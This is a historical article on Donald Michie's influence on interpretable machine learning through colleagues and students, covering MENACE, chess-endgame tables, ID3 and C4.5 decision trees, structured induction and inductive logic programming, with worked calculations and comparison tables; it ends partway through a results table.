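# Donald Michie's influence on machine learning through his students and protégés

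## What Michie wanted from machine learning, and who worked with him (to 1978)

Donald Michie (1923–2007) was a British scientist who founded machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh. His main subject was machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves with experience or derives its own rules from examples. He won a classics scholarship to Oxford in 1942 but spent the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he became friends with the mathematician Alan Turing. He remained interested in Turing's idea that a computer might get better at a task through experience. After the war he took a doctorate in mammalian genetics, and in 1958 he came to Edinburgh to teach surgical science. The University of Edinburgh's *Curriculum Vitae* for Michie dates his Experimental Programming Unit there to 1965 and his personal chair of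 machine intelligence to 1967. In the early 1980s he co-founded the Turing Institute, an AI laboratory in Glasgow, and moved his work there.

Michie came to believe that a learning program should give people something they can read and use, as well as correct answers. Four researchers in his circle, Ross Quinlan, Stephen Muggleton, Ivan Bratko and Claude Sammut, built methods relevant to this goal. Only Muggleton was his student.

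A training example is one case with its answer attached, such as a chess position labelled "lost". An attribute is a named property of the case with a fixed set of values, such as whether the knight is next to its king (yes or no). A rule connects attribute values to an answer, for instance "if the knight is away from its king and the rook can trap it, the position is lost". Symbolic learning is machine learning whose results are rules, trees or logic of this kind, which a person can in principle read. A neural network instead stores what it has learned as many connection strengths.

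### Matchboxes and scores

Michie's first learning machine, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine (MENACE), was not symbolic in this sense. He built it from matchboxes and coloured beads to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and described it in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. MENACE had one box for each of the 287 positions the opening player can meet, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. The colour of each bead in a box stood for a possible move from that position. To choose a move, the operator shook and tilted the box, then played the move that matched the first bead to reach the front.

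MENACE learned after each game. If it had lost, the operator removed the chosen bead from each of the three or four boxes used. After a draw, the operator returned the beads and added one extra of the chosen colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. The box for the opening move started with four beads of each colour, and the boxes for later turns with three, two and then one, so one defeat removed a move from the last boxes for good. A single bead therefore changed the chances most near the end of a game, where a bad choice was more likely to have caused the result.

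A program on a Pegasus 2 computer then simulated the matchboxes, using odds instead of beads. If a move has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). After a win, the program multiplied the odds of each move it had made by a fixed number, which was larger for later moves. After a loss, it divided the odds by the same number. For example, a move with probability 2/5 has odds of 2:3, so a multiplier of 2 raises the odds to 4:3 and the probability to 4/7. When both sides learned, play was close to expert after a few hundred games. When the opening side learned against an opponent who moved at random, neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie thought the reinforcement was too strong, so early accidents had a lasting effect.

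He called the general method BOXES. Its best-known task was to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The method divides the possible states of the cart and pole into compartments and keeps a score for each push in each compartment. According to the University of Edinburgh, industry soon used the same method for automatic control, including in a steel mill.

The approach worked well within its limits, but it stored only scores. Anyone who opened MENACE's boxes after a tournament could count the beads to see which move the machine was now most likely to make, but could not find out why. Nothing learned in one box carried over to another, even when the two positions were very similar.

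In 1973 Michie wrote that a program's store of past results should hold general descriptions, each covering a class of strategically similar positions. The program would recognise a situation as type A and do whatever type A called for. Such a store is far smaller, and a person could read it too.

### The human window

Any computable task can be done by looking up answers in a table or by using a procedure to work each one out. Michie drew on this in 1968 with "memo functions", which save their results to avoid computing them twice. In chess endgames, a person can make little use of either form, because the table demands too much memory and the procedure too much calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the range between them, where programs need little enough of both for a person to follow.

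The table extreme is easy to make concrete with KRKN, the ending of king and rook against king and knight, which became the shared test problem of Michie's circle. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, built a complete table for it by working backwards:

- Set 0 holds the positions, with the knight's side to move, that this side has already lost.
- Set 1 holds every position in which the rook's side has at least one move into set 0.
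- Set 2 holds every remaining position in which all the moves open to the knight's side lead into set 1.
- The construction alternates in this way until no new positions turn up.

A position's set number is then the number of half-moves to the loss if both sides play their best. To play perfectly, the rook's side moves to the lowest-numbered set it can reach, while the knight's side leaves the sets if it can and otherwise moves to the highest-numbered one. Such tables contain roughly one to ten million positions. Three people, including Niblett, built the KRKN table independently and their results agreed, so the table is very reliable.

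Such tables are also close to useless for teaching. Niblett recounts a test in Toronto in 1978, where two International Masters, one of them a former world correspondence champion, each played with the queen against a similar table that defended with a rook. The ending is a theoretical win for the queen, but neither man could win it. The table defended by separating its king from its rook, which accepted chess theory treats as risky, and seeing its moves did not teach the masters the idea behind them.

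At the other extreme is a short program that contains the rules of chess, a formula for scoring positions and an instruction to look ahead. It needs little memory but a great deal of calculation. Belle, the computer world champion in 1980, evaluated more than 150,000 positions a second. Niblett gives a simple pawn ending in which White's king walks across the board and takes a pawn, which Black's king cannot prevent because it is needed elsewhere. Most players find the plan quickly. A program that only searches has to look seventeen half-moves ahead to find the capture. If there are five legal moves a turn, that makes about 760 billion lines of play before any pruning, a calculation no person could check, let alone learn from.

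A player who sees the pawn plan at once is using a modest stock of patterns and a little lookahead, and a program inside the human window would have to do much the same. Van Emden and Vellino extend the idea to philosophy in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. They argue that the trade-off between time and memory in chess endgames hints at what a machine's mental representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thought. Michie's practical aim was to have programs in a form that people could follow, which did not depend on so large a claim.

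### Writing the knowledge by hand

Asking an expert was the obvious way to get such a program, but builders of expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to problems in the same field, had already found this slow. Much expertise is intuitive, and experts struggle to put it into words. Michie called this difficulty the "Feigenbaum bottleneck", after the American expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum. It is also called the "knowledge bottleneck".

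Chess knowledge was hard to turn into programs, even though masters had been writing it down for centuries. The standard textbook on endings with only kings and pawns runs to several hundred pages and still only summarises many results. One programmer reported in 1974 that he had very great difficulty writing a correct program even for king and rook against a bare king, an ending that beginners learn to win.

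Michie's answer in 1976 was Advice Language 1 (AL1), which Bratko, who worked in Ljubljana, used to write chess programs. *An Efficient Implementation of Advice Language 2* (Bratko, Kononenko and Mozetič, 1982) explains that the advice languages were meant to make it easier to apply knowledge to combinatorial problems. The programmer writes pieces of advice rather than specifying moves. Each piece states a goal to reach (the "better goal"), a condition that must stay true on the way (the "holding goal") and limits on which moves to consider. For the knight's side in KRKN, a piece of advice might have "the knight stands next to its king" as its better goal and "the knight is not lost" as its holding goal, and might allow only moves that bring the two pieces together.

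The system then looks for a forcing tree, which contains one chosen move wherever the program's side is to play and every legal reply by the opponent. Every branch must reach the goal. If the search finds such a tree, the program plays from it; if not, it tries the next piece of advice. The search stays small because the limits rule out most moves. A player can read the advice and dispute it because the goals are chess ideas.

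Bratko wrote the KRKN advice for the knight's side, which is usually fighting for a draw. He reported in *Implementing Search Heuristics Using the AL1 Advice-Taking System* (1979) that the program, built from comparatively simple concepts, performed about as well as a chess master. The program seems to fall well inside the human window.

Niblett could test Bratko's KRKN advice more rigorously because he had the complete table. Bratko had already written a second version to correct errors in the first, and Niblett showed that the second also contained errors. This is consistent with Bratko's result, since Niblett also found that masters struggle to play KRKN correctly, so a program can match a master and still lose drawn positions. The more serious problem was that attempts to correct the advice produced a system that was difficult to modify step by step and "conceptually opaque". This problem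 did not arise in the simpler ending of king and rook against king, where Bratko's advice was provably correct. On this evidence, hand-written advice was readable for easy problems but became harder to understand as exceptions accumulated.

Niblett called coding chess knowledge "time consuming and tedious", and suggested starting from a partial solution and letting a program induce what was missing. The endgame tables made this practical because they provided millions of training examples, each labelled with the correct answer.

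### Others with the same idea

Symbolic learning began with researchers other than Michie. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, credits Patrick Winston, a doctoral student at MIT around 1970, with the turn to this approach. From line drawings of arches and non-arches, Winston's program learned to describe an arch as two blocks that do not touch each other and together support a roof. At Stanford, Bruce Buchanan's Meta-DENDRAL learned rules for how molecules break up inside a mass spectrometer. From fewer than a dozen spectra, it produced rules for one small family of steroids, and a refereed chemistry journal published them. Mitchell's account does not connect either project to Michie.

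Michie's influence on Ryszard Michalski is less clear. Michalski devised a form of logic in 1973, largely so that people could read what his programs learned, and he wanted descriptions with few alternatives and few conditions. Sammut, in *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, counts him among the first in the field to care about the human use of the results, and adds that he was "influenced to some extent by Donald Michie". Sammut later worked with Michie and admits that his history is "not entirely unbiased", so the remark is weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, it makes Michie one of several influences on Michalski.

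### Students, visitors and colleagues

Niblett, Muggleton and Alen Shapiro wrote doctoral theses under Michie. Niblett thanks him as "my supervisor". In *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* (1986), Muggleton names him as primary supervisor and "a source of constant inspiration and encouragement". The University of Edinburgh describes Shapiro as Michie's student.

Bratko was Michie's co-author. The computer scientist Maarten van Emden spent the summer of 1980 in Edinburgh as Michie's guest, and in a recollection reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki he described a unit "alive with work" on chess endgames. He remembered Niblett and Shapiro as students there, and Bratko as someone who "visited frequently". Because AL1 was Michie's system, Bratko's early chess work clearly drew on Michie's.

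Sammut studied machine learning under Brian Cohen, his thesis adviser at the University of New South Wales, before he worked with Michie. He traces his first learning program, Marvin, through Cohen's work to that of Ranan Banerji, who was proposing logic as a language for learned concepts in 1964.

Gordon Plotkin's connection to Michie is harder to establish. His Edinburgh thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, laid foundations on which Muggleton would build. Reference works disagree about his supervisor, and some name Michie. Plotkin certainly worked in Michie's department. In *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, Plotkin (1970) credits a colleague there, Robin Popplestone, with the central idea that two logical statements have a least general statement covering both. The evidence supports crediting Michie only with building the department where the two men met.

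Accounts of Michie's influence on Quinlan differ in emphasis. The University of Edinburgh says Quinlan was "stimulated by Michie's guidance" at Stanford. Quinlan described a looser connection in an interview with Mitchell. He had earned his doctorate years earlier under the psychologist Earl Hunt, and was on sabbatical at Stanford when he sat in on a course Michie was teaching. Michie set the class a problem about KRKN, and Quinlan, who was not enrolled, wrote a program for it.

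## Decision trees from chess endgames: Quinlan and Shapiro (1978 to 1993)

The program Quinlan wrote for Michie's KRKN problem became ID3 (Iterative Dichotomiser Three), which learns decision trees from examples. A decision tree classifies a case by testing one attribute at a time. Each test has a branch for every value the attribute can take, and each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the answer. A person might be able to read a small tree that gave the same answers as the endgame tables.

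### The problem and the tree

Michie taught the Stanford course in 1978. Michie (1985) recalls in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that he had brought the problem from Edinburgh, where his group thought it too complex to program by conventional means. The task was to recognise KRKN positions in which the knight's side is lost in two half-moves, meaning that whatever it plays, the rook's side can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A master sees this in a few seconds. Quinlan (1986) writes in *Induction of Decision Trees* that the program had to decide from patterns on the board alone, without searching through moves.

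Quinlan told Mitchell that the challenge reminded him of Hunt's decision trees, which he had learned about as a doctoral student and then put "in the back of my mind for fifteen years or so". His first program was about 95% accurate, and he got it to 100% the next year. Michie, however, remembered a program that solved the problem by the end of term.

Hunt's Concept Learning System of 1966 already grew decision trees from the top down. To choose a test, it weighed the cost of measuring an attribute against the cost of a wrong answer, and it looked several levels ahead, much as a chess program does. This could take a lot of computation. Quinlan also grew trees from the top down but dropped the lookahead. He chose tests by how much information they gave, as the mathematician Peter Gacs had suggested.

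Quinlan got the decision tree from Hunt and the problem from Michie. The problem mattered a good deal, because Quinlan had known about Hunt's trees for years without developing them. In 1986 he thanked Michie for "stimulus and suggestions provided over many years", which suggests that Michie's influence lasted well beyond one class exercise.

### How ID3 chooses a test

Quinlan explained the method with 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unspecified activity (class P) and five unsuitable (class N). Each morning has four attributes: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. ID3 begins by measuring how mixed the examples are. For *p* examples of class P and *n* of class N, the measure is

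*I*(*p*, *n*) = −[*p*/(*p* + *n*)] log₂[*p*/(*p* + *n*)] − [*n*/(*p* + *n*)] log₂[*n*/(*p* + *n*)]

This is the entropy of the set, in bits. It is 0 when all the examples belong to one class (taking 0 log 0 as 0) and 1 when the two classes are the same size. For the 14 mornings, *I*(9, 5) = 0.940.

Next, ID3 works out how mixed the examples would still be after a split. Suppose attribute *A* divides them into groups, with *pᵢ* examples of class P and *nᵢ* of class N in group *i*. The remaining entropy is the average over the groups, weighted by their size, and the gain is the reduction:

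*E*(*A*) = Σ [(*pᵢ* + *nᵢ*)/(*p* + *n*)] *I*(*pᵢ*, *nᵢ*)

gain(*A*) = *I*(*p*, *n*) − *E*(*A*)

Take outlook. Of the five sunny mornings, two are suitable and three are not, which gives an entropy of 0.971. All four overcast mornings are suitable, so their entropy is 0. The five rainy ones divide three to two, again 0.971. The average is (5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694, and the gain is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. The other attributes do worse:

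| Attribute | Suitable and unsuitable mornings for each value | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny 2 and 3; overcast 4 and 0; rain 3 and 2 | 0.246 |
| Humidity | high 3 and 4; normal 6 and 1 | 0.151 |
| Wind | windy 3 and 3; calm 6 and 2 | 0.048 |
| Temperature | hot 2 and 2; mild 4 and 2; cool 3 and 1 | 0.029 |

ID3 therefore puts outlook at the root and repeats the calculation inside each group. The overcast group needs no further test. Humidity separates the sunny mornings perfectly, and wind separates the rainy ones. The finished tree has eight nodes, counting tests and leaves, and does not use temperature. It is easy to put into words: go out if it is overcast, if it is sunny and not humid, or if it is raining and not windy.

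Many other trees fit the same 14 mornings. Quinlan preferred simple ones because they are more likely to reflect something real about the problem, and so to classify new cases correctly. ID3 usually finds a fairly simple tree, but it may miss a better one because it picks each test without looking ahead. It can also use only the attributes it is given. If two examples have the same value for every attribute but belong to different classes, no tree can separate them, and a person has to think of another attribute.

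### The window, and the chess results

To handle large sets of examples, Quinlan added an outer loop to ID3. The program takes a random subset of the examples, the "window", and builds a tree that classifies them all correctly. It then tests the tree on the remaining examples and adds some of those it gets wrong to the window. It discards the tree and builds a new one from the larger window, repeating the process until it finds no more errors. Michie noted that people find discarding the tree shocking, since they prefer to patch a theory they already have. Quinlan found correct trees after only a few rounds for up to 30,000 examples with up to 50 attributes. The method is guaranteed to succeed only if the window can grow to include every example, although he had not met that difficulty in practice.

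After solving Michie's problem, Quinlan moved on to KRKN positions lost in three half-moves, in which the rook's side must find a move that leaves the knight's side without a defence. Masters can need half a minute to judge such a position and are occasionally wrong. Quinlan described 1.4 million positions with 49 yes-or-no attributes. Many positions shared a description, so there were only 715 distinct descriptions. A correct decision tree for these had about 150 nodes by Quinlan's account and 177 by Michie's.

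The computer took 34 seconds to produce the tree. Quinlan had spent months writing the best search program he could for the same task, and the tree ran five times faster than his program. The comparison somewhat overstates ID3's advantage, because the 34 seconds leave out the human work of devising the attributes.

Quinlan also tested the trees on cases that had not been used to build them. Trees built from a random fifth of the 715 descriptions classified over 84% of the rest correctly, compared with about 65% for always guessing the more common class. Accuracy was almost the same for a version with 39 attributes and 551 descriptions. On a simpler task, with 1,987 descriptions and a correct tree of 48 nodes, accuracy was 98%.

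Quinlan presented ID3 in 1980 at the first machine learning workshop, at Carnegie Mellon University. Thomas Dietterich, then a student, told Mitchell it was the most interesting talk there. Dietterich remembered ID3's aim as compressing giant endgame tables into a small tree without losing any information, an aim it had achieved.

### Accurate but opaque

Michie wanted trees that people could understand, not just compact ones. He reported that a chess master found the three-half-move tree "completely opaque", without even "a few glimmers of sense here and there". His Edinburgh group had the same problem with other endgames, as did industrial partners with circuit-board faults and process control. Quinlan accepted the criticism, writing in 1986 that experts often recognised little in a tree for their own field. He called this the chief obstacle to building large expert systems by induction.

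Michie thought an opaque program acceptable for some purposes but not for running a nuclear power station. Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) gives a milder example from the Hoogovens steelworks. Productivity at its strip mill fell abruptly in 1975, after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late. Output fell below that of plants with traditional controls.

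### Structured induction

Shapiro's remedy was to divide the problem before any learning took place. He credits this method, structured induction, to himself and Niblett, but it is credited to Michie and Shapiro in Michie's curriculum vitae at the University of Edinburgh. Whoever had the idea, Michie's contribution to this work is much clearer than his contribution to ID3. Michie's research grant supported part of his two students' project, and he proposed the method for generating explanations from the finished rules.

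The procedure borrows from structured programming:

1. An expert lists the features that matter most to the problem.
2. A programmer writes code for the features that are simple enough. Each of the others becomes a named subproblem, which the expert breaks down in the same way.
3. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies examples for one subproblem, and ID3 builds a small tree from them.
4. The expert inspects the tree and adds examples it gets wrong. If two examples look the same to the program but have different answers, either one of them is mistaken or the attributes need changing.
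5. The finished tree then serves as a single attribute in the problem above it.

The main trial was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, on the square a7, against a king and rook. White is to move, and the question is whether White wins. There are 209,718 legal positions, and none of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered the ending. His solution has nine linked trees with 108 nodes in all, and no tree uses more than seven attributes. The top tree runs through five tests in order and stops at the first "yes":

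| Test | Answer if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | won | 21,391 |
| Can Black usefully delay the pawn's promotion? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a delayed skewer? | not won | 101 |
| None of these | won | 108,434 |

In a skewer, the rook checks the king, and when the king moves away, the rook takes the piece behind it. The tests for delays and for delayed skewers have their own trees. One useful delay is a check that forces White to move the king instead of the pawn.

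Shapiro had no table of correct answers when he began. He and two Illinois graduate students, none of them a strong player, built a first version in about four person-weeks. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then looked for positions it would misclassify, in several rounds that took another six person-weeks. When a complete table became available, it showed that the first version had misclassified 1,918 positions and the last only 15. Shapiro corrected those 15 in under two hours.

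He could do this quickly because the program printed a commentary on its reasoning, as Michie had proposed. For one position, the commentary says in effect that the black king guards the square the rook needs, which gives Black a double attack, delays promotion and so keeps White from winning. The commentary was not always what a player would have said. ID3 left out the test for checkmate because other tests happened to give the right answer in those positions, so the program could classify a checkmate correctly but print a different reason.

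Shapiro also had ID3 solve the ending without the structure, using the same basic attributes. The 50 resulting trees were all correct and averaged about 96 nodes, slightly fewer than the structured version, so size cannot explain why people found the structured version readable and the others not. The structured version was arranged under ideas that chess players already use.

The structure also reduced the number of examples needed from 175 to 61. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the structure, its trees were only 72% correct on average, not far above the 62% from always answering "won". Most of the knowledge of the ending in the finished program came from the people who divided up the problem.

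The method still depends on people to supply the subproblems and write the attributes, which averaged about 15 lines of code each. The structured rule also took more computation to run than the unstructured trees, which needed 15.5% less. The method eased the knowledge bottleneck but did not remove it. Experts only had to name what mattered and give examples, without stating complete rules, but Shapiro did not know how he would have found a sufficient set of attributes without first working through the structure.

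Structure did not guarantee readability either. In an earlier experiment on king and pawn against king, Shapiro and Niblett had a complete table from the start, and they often altered an attribute just to correct a single error. The trees stayed small, but the difficulty had moved into the code behind each test, and Shapiro judged the attributes "cumbersome and internally opaque".

Shapiro turned the rook-and-pawn rules into a written manual and thought it could help people learn the ending. His evidence was mostly that experts approved of the rules. He added that he had known nothing about the ending when he started and could later discuss it with Kopec on equal terms. But he had spent weeks building the rules, so his progress does not show that people could learn the ending by reading them.

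### Industrial uses

Niblett and a colleague extended ID3 to handle whole-number attributes, and several commercial programs followed. One of them, RuleMaster, let users arrange small trees in a hierarchy, using a language that Muggleton had designed in Edinburgh. Its users built WILLARD from about 140 examples, arranged in 30 modules, to forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Another RuleMaster system diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers. According to Michie, it agreed with the expert it was modelled on in all 30 test cases, though this agreement cannot show whether the expert was right.

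The largest claim concerns Westinghouse. In his own curriculum vitae, Michie lists a 1984 rule-based program for controlling a uranium refining plant and credits it with raising yield from less than 85% to about 95% and saving more than $10 million a year. Quinlan, citing a letter in a trade journal, describes what is probably the same project as a fuel-enrichment application that increased revenue by more than $10 million a year. Neither account gives the measurements behind the figure, so it is best treated as a claim by people with an interest in the method.

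### C4.5 and the trees in use now

Real data also contain mistakes, which make trees less readable as well as less accurate. If someone mislabels one overcast morning in the weather example, the smallest tree that fits the data grows from eight nodes to twelve. Quinlan's first solution was to stop growing a branch unless a statistical test showed, with about 99% confidence, that the next attribute was relevant.

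Another weakness emerged in Ljubljana, where Bratko's group was applying ID3 to medicine. ID3 chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over attributes that specialists considered more relevant. Information gain favours attributes with many values, because splitting examples into many small groups makes each group look purer. An attribute with a different random value for every patient would have the highest possible gain but be useless for prediction.

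Bratko's group solved this problem by allowing only two branches at each test, which produced smaller and more accurate trees that people found harder to understand. Quinlan's alternative, the gain ratio, divides an attribute's gain by the information in the attribute's own value, which is larger when there are many values. For the weather data, outlook scores 0.246/1.578 = 0.156 and humidity 0.151/1.000 = 0.151, so outlook still ranks higher, but only slightly. To avoid favoring attributes that carry almost no information, Quinlan applied the ratio only to those with at least average gain. On the chess task with 551 descriptions, the gain ratio produced a tree of 143 nodes, compared with 175 for the smallest tree known before.

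Quinlan used the gain ratio in C4.5, ID3's successor, which he described in a 1993 book. C4.5 grows a full tree and then prunes it, replacing a branch with a single leaf where, by a cautious estimate, this will not increase errors on new cases. It can also turn each path from root to leaf into an if-then rule, such as "if it is sunny and humid, stay in", and then remove conditions and whole rules that do not help. A short list of rules is easier to understand than a large tree, so this partly achieved what Michie had asked for, without an expert to supply the structure. But the rules use only the attributes in the data, and C4.5 does not group them under broader concepts as Shapiro's experts did.

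C4.5 became a standard tool. In 2006, a leading data-mining conference ranked it first among the field's top ten algorithms (Wu, 2007, *2007 IEEE ICDM Research Contributions Award*). In 2026, Mitchell judged that by 2010 decision trees were probably among the most commercially used approaches in machine learning.

Many current applications combine trees into ensembles. A random forest takes a vote among hundreds of trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Both are usually more accurate than a single tree. A person can read any one of the trees, but the answer depends on all of them, and nobody can follow several hundred at once. Software can estimate which attributes most affected a particular answer, but that does not give people a rule they could apply themselves.

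## Logic programs, a model of the heart and cloned pilots: Muggleton, Bratko and Sammut (1984 to 2000)

Shapiro's method gave readable trees only after an expert had divided up the problem. In his doctoral work under Michie, Muggleton looked for programs that could do part of the dividing. One experiment used the chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, which books had treated as a draw since 1851. In 1983 a complete table showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves.

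Muggleton worked only on the opening phase, in which White has about twelve moves to free a bishop shut in the corner. From a description of how to play it by the endgame specialist John Roycroft, he extracted four yes-or-no attributes, four kinds of action and six sequences of moves. He added seven more sequences to cover bad play by Black. His program merged all 13 sequences into a chart of five states, each with a small rule for choosing White's action and the next state. Roycroft found the result intuitively correct. He considered the positions where Black can delay the white king the hardest to describe, and the program had put these in a separate state. Michie and Hayes-Michie reprinted the study in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), a report to the US Army institute that funded some of the group's research.

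### Duce: the program proposes, a person names

Muggleton's next program, Duce, started from a long list of specific rules and shortened it step by step. It had six ways of rewriting rules, the simplest of which was to drop conditions. Given "it is a fish if it has gills, fins and scales and is large" and "it is a fish if it has gills, scales and a tail and is small", Duce could propose "it is a fish if it has gills and scales". That cuts ten symbols to three, counting each condition and each conclusion as one symbol.

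Other rewrites created new terms. If two rules for stacking toy blocks both required that block B is on A and that C is on B, Duce could replace the shared conditions with a new term and ask the user to name it, for example "stack". At each step it looked for the rewrite that saved the most symbols. The user could reject any proposal that made no sense, so an expert still had to judge concepts but no longer had to think of them first.

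Muggleton tried Duce on Shapiro's rook-and-pawn ending, using 3,196 examples, with Bratko and Niblett answering its questions. The resulting structure resembled Shapiro's but was about ten times as large. In *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction*, Muggleton (1987) reported that Bratko found the proposed concepts meaningful.

In a second trial, Duce received 227 cases of children with learning disabilities, each with about 100 test results and a neuropsychologist's judgement of whether the left parietal lobe of the brain was working normally. The neuropsychologist answered 53 questions, and the finished rules agreed with him on 43 of 48 other cases (90%). An expert system that he had built by hand agreed with his diagnoses only 63% of the time. Building the Duce rules took two to three days, compared with two to three months for the equivalent part of the older system.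 The comparison may somewhat overstate Duce's advantage, because the test cases were already in use while the rules were being built.

The neuropsychologist rejected about ten proposals for each one he accepted. When Muggleton had the program accept every proposal, agreement fell to 25%. Duce automated the search for concepts but still depended on a person to tell good ones from bad.

### Inductive logic programming

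Duce's rules had no variables, so they could express a relation such as "the two kings are on neighbouring squares" only by listing every case. Michael Bain, a colleague at the Turing Institute, tried to use Duce to learn which chess positions are legal, and failed. Muggleton therefore moved to logic programs, whose if-then clauses can contain variables. In 1991 he named the field inductive logic programming (ILP).

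An ILP learner receives background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻. It must find a hypothesis *H*, itself a set of clauses, such that

*B* and *H* together entail every example in *E*⁺

*B* and *H* together entail no example in *E*⁻

A bare list of the positive examples meets both conditions, so a learner also needs a reason to prefer short, general hypotheses.

Muggleton's first method was to run deduction backwards. Prolog programs draw conclusions by a step called resolution. From the rule "Y is a child of X if X is the father of Y" and the fact "Bob is the father of Sharon", resolution matches X with Bob and Y with Sharon, and concludes that Sharon is Bob's child. Riddle (1999) uses this family in lecture notes to explain the inverse. Inverse resolution starts with the conclusion and the fact, and looks for a rule that would lead from one to the other.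 Putting variables in place of the names gives

child(Y, X) ← father(X, Y)

Many other rules would also work, which is why induction needs more guidance than deduction. In his paper on Progol, a later program, Muggleton credits the nineteenth-century economist Stanley Jevons with the first deep mathematical study of induction as inverted deduction.

Inverse resolution can also invent relations. Suppose the learner has reached two rules about grandfathers, where a comma means "and":

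grandfather(X, Z) ← father(X, Y), father(Y, Z)

grandfather(X, Z) ← father(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)

They differ only in the last condition. A step called intra-construction keeps what they share and puts a new relation, *p*, where they differ:

grandfather(X, Z) ← father(X, Y), *p*(Y, Z)

*p*(Y, Z) ← father(Y, Z)

*p*(Y, Z) ← mother(Y, Z)

Resolving the first clause with either of the others gives back one of the original rules. A person who sees the definition of *p* will call it "parent". The learner can then replace "father" with "parent" in its rule about children, a step called absorption that Muggleton took from Sammut and Banerji. The new rule also covers the children of mothers, although the only child in the examples was Bob's. This generalisation is true, but the logic does not guarantee it.

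Cigol ("logic" spelled backwards), which Muggleton wrote with Wray Buntine, worked in this way and put its proposals to a user. Michie and Hayes-Michie print a session on illegal chess positions with king and rook against king. The user entered two positions with the rook on h1, one with the kings on c4 and d5 and the other with the kings on c5 and d6. Cigol first proposed that any position with the kings on those two files and the rook on h1 is illegal, which the user rejected. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. The user named it "adjacent", although its definition still contained only those two pairs.

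Early versions of Cigol made many pointless proposals based on coincidences. Muggleton addressed this by measuring compression. If a hypothesis, together with the details needed to recover the examples from it, takes *k* fewer bits than the examples, the probability that random data would allow this saving is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A saving of ten bits thus gives more than 99.9% confidence that the pattern is not a coincidence, though it does not show that the hypothesis is true.

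Cigol also relied on error-free examples and frequent answers from its user. Golem, which Muggleton and Cao Feng described in 1990, did not need those answers. It took pairs of positive examples and used Plotkin's least general generalisation to build the most specific clause that covered both, given the background knowledge. It then generalised that clause further while excluding the negative examples. Progol, from 1995, built the most specific clause that explained a single example, then searched the simpler clauses contained in it for the best compression.

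Chemists soon found a use for ILP. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes a study of 55 drugs that block an enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli*. An ILP program produced 59 rules for when one drug would work better than another, based on the size, polarity and other properties of the chemical groups at particular positions. The researchers then picked out the most common features by hand and combined them into seven "consensus rules". These were right about 85% of the time in cross-validation, compared with about 67% for ILP, neural networks or regression alone. The gain came after people read and reworked the rules, which they could not have done with a neural network's connection strengths.

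### Quinlan's FOIL

Quinlan extended ID3 to learn the same kind of clauses. In *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, Quinlan (1990) described FOIL, which builds a clause by adding conditions until it covers no negative examples. FOIL then sets aside the positive examples that the clause covers and starts another clause.

FOIL chooses each condition by a version of information gain. If the current clause covers *T*⁺ positive and *T*⁻ negative cases, the information needed to signal that a case is positive is

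*I* = −log₂[*T*⁺/(*T*⁺ + *T*⁻)]

The gain from a condition is the number of positive cases that satisfy it, multiplied by the fall in *I*. Unlike ID3's measure, which treats the two classes alike, this one concentrates on the positive cases, because a clause only has to describe those.

Quinlan's example is a network of nine points joined by one-way links, and the task is to define "X can reach Y". FOIL first finds the clause that X can reach Y if X has a link to Y. It begins the second clause with "X has a link to Z", which leaves 18 positive and 54 negative cases, so *I* is 2 bits. Two conditions would each remove all the negative cases. "Z has a link to Y" keeps six positive cases, a gain of 6 × 2 = 12. "Z can reach Y" keeps ten, a gain of 10 × 2 = 20, so FOIL chooses it. The resulting definition refers to itself and works for any network, which no tree over a fixed list of attributes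 could express.

FOIL was fast because it needed no answers from a user and seldom backtracked. Unlike Duce and Cigol, it did not invent new relations.

### The 1989 comparison

In *An Experimental Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Formalisms*, Muggleton, Bain and colleagues (1989) tested people and programs on the same problem. Each example used six numbers to give the file and rank of a white king, a white rook and a black king, and was labelled "yes" if the position was illegal with White to move and "no" otherwise. A position is illegal if two pieces share a square, the kings are next to each other, or the rook already has the black king in check. About a third of all arrangements are illegal, so always answering "legal" is right about two-thirds of the time.

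The human learners were four teenage office workers who did not know chess. They had found no meaningful pattern after several hours with the numbers, but they did much better with pictures of the positions. In a separate trial, a professional data analyst used statistical tools to work out a complete and correct rule from the numbers in two days.

In *Learning Nonrecursive Definitions of Relations with LINUS*, Lavrač, Džeroski and Grobelnik give the programs' scores and add results for FOIL and their own program, LINUS, on the same data. Michie and Bain separately tested XpertRule, a commercial descendant of ID3.

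| Learner | Knowledge supplied besides the coordinates | Training positions | Accuracy on new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duce | none | 100 | 33.7% |
| Duce | none | 1,000 | 37.7% |
| Cigol | none | 100 | 77.2% |
| XpertRule | none | 700 | 69.0% |
| XpertRule | 15 differences between coordinates | about 700 | 96.7% and 98.7% (two runs) |
| FOIL | "adjacent" and "less than" | 100 | 90.8% |
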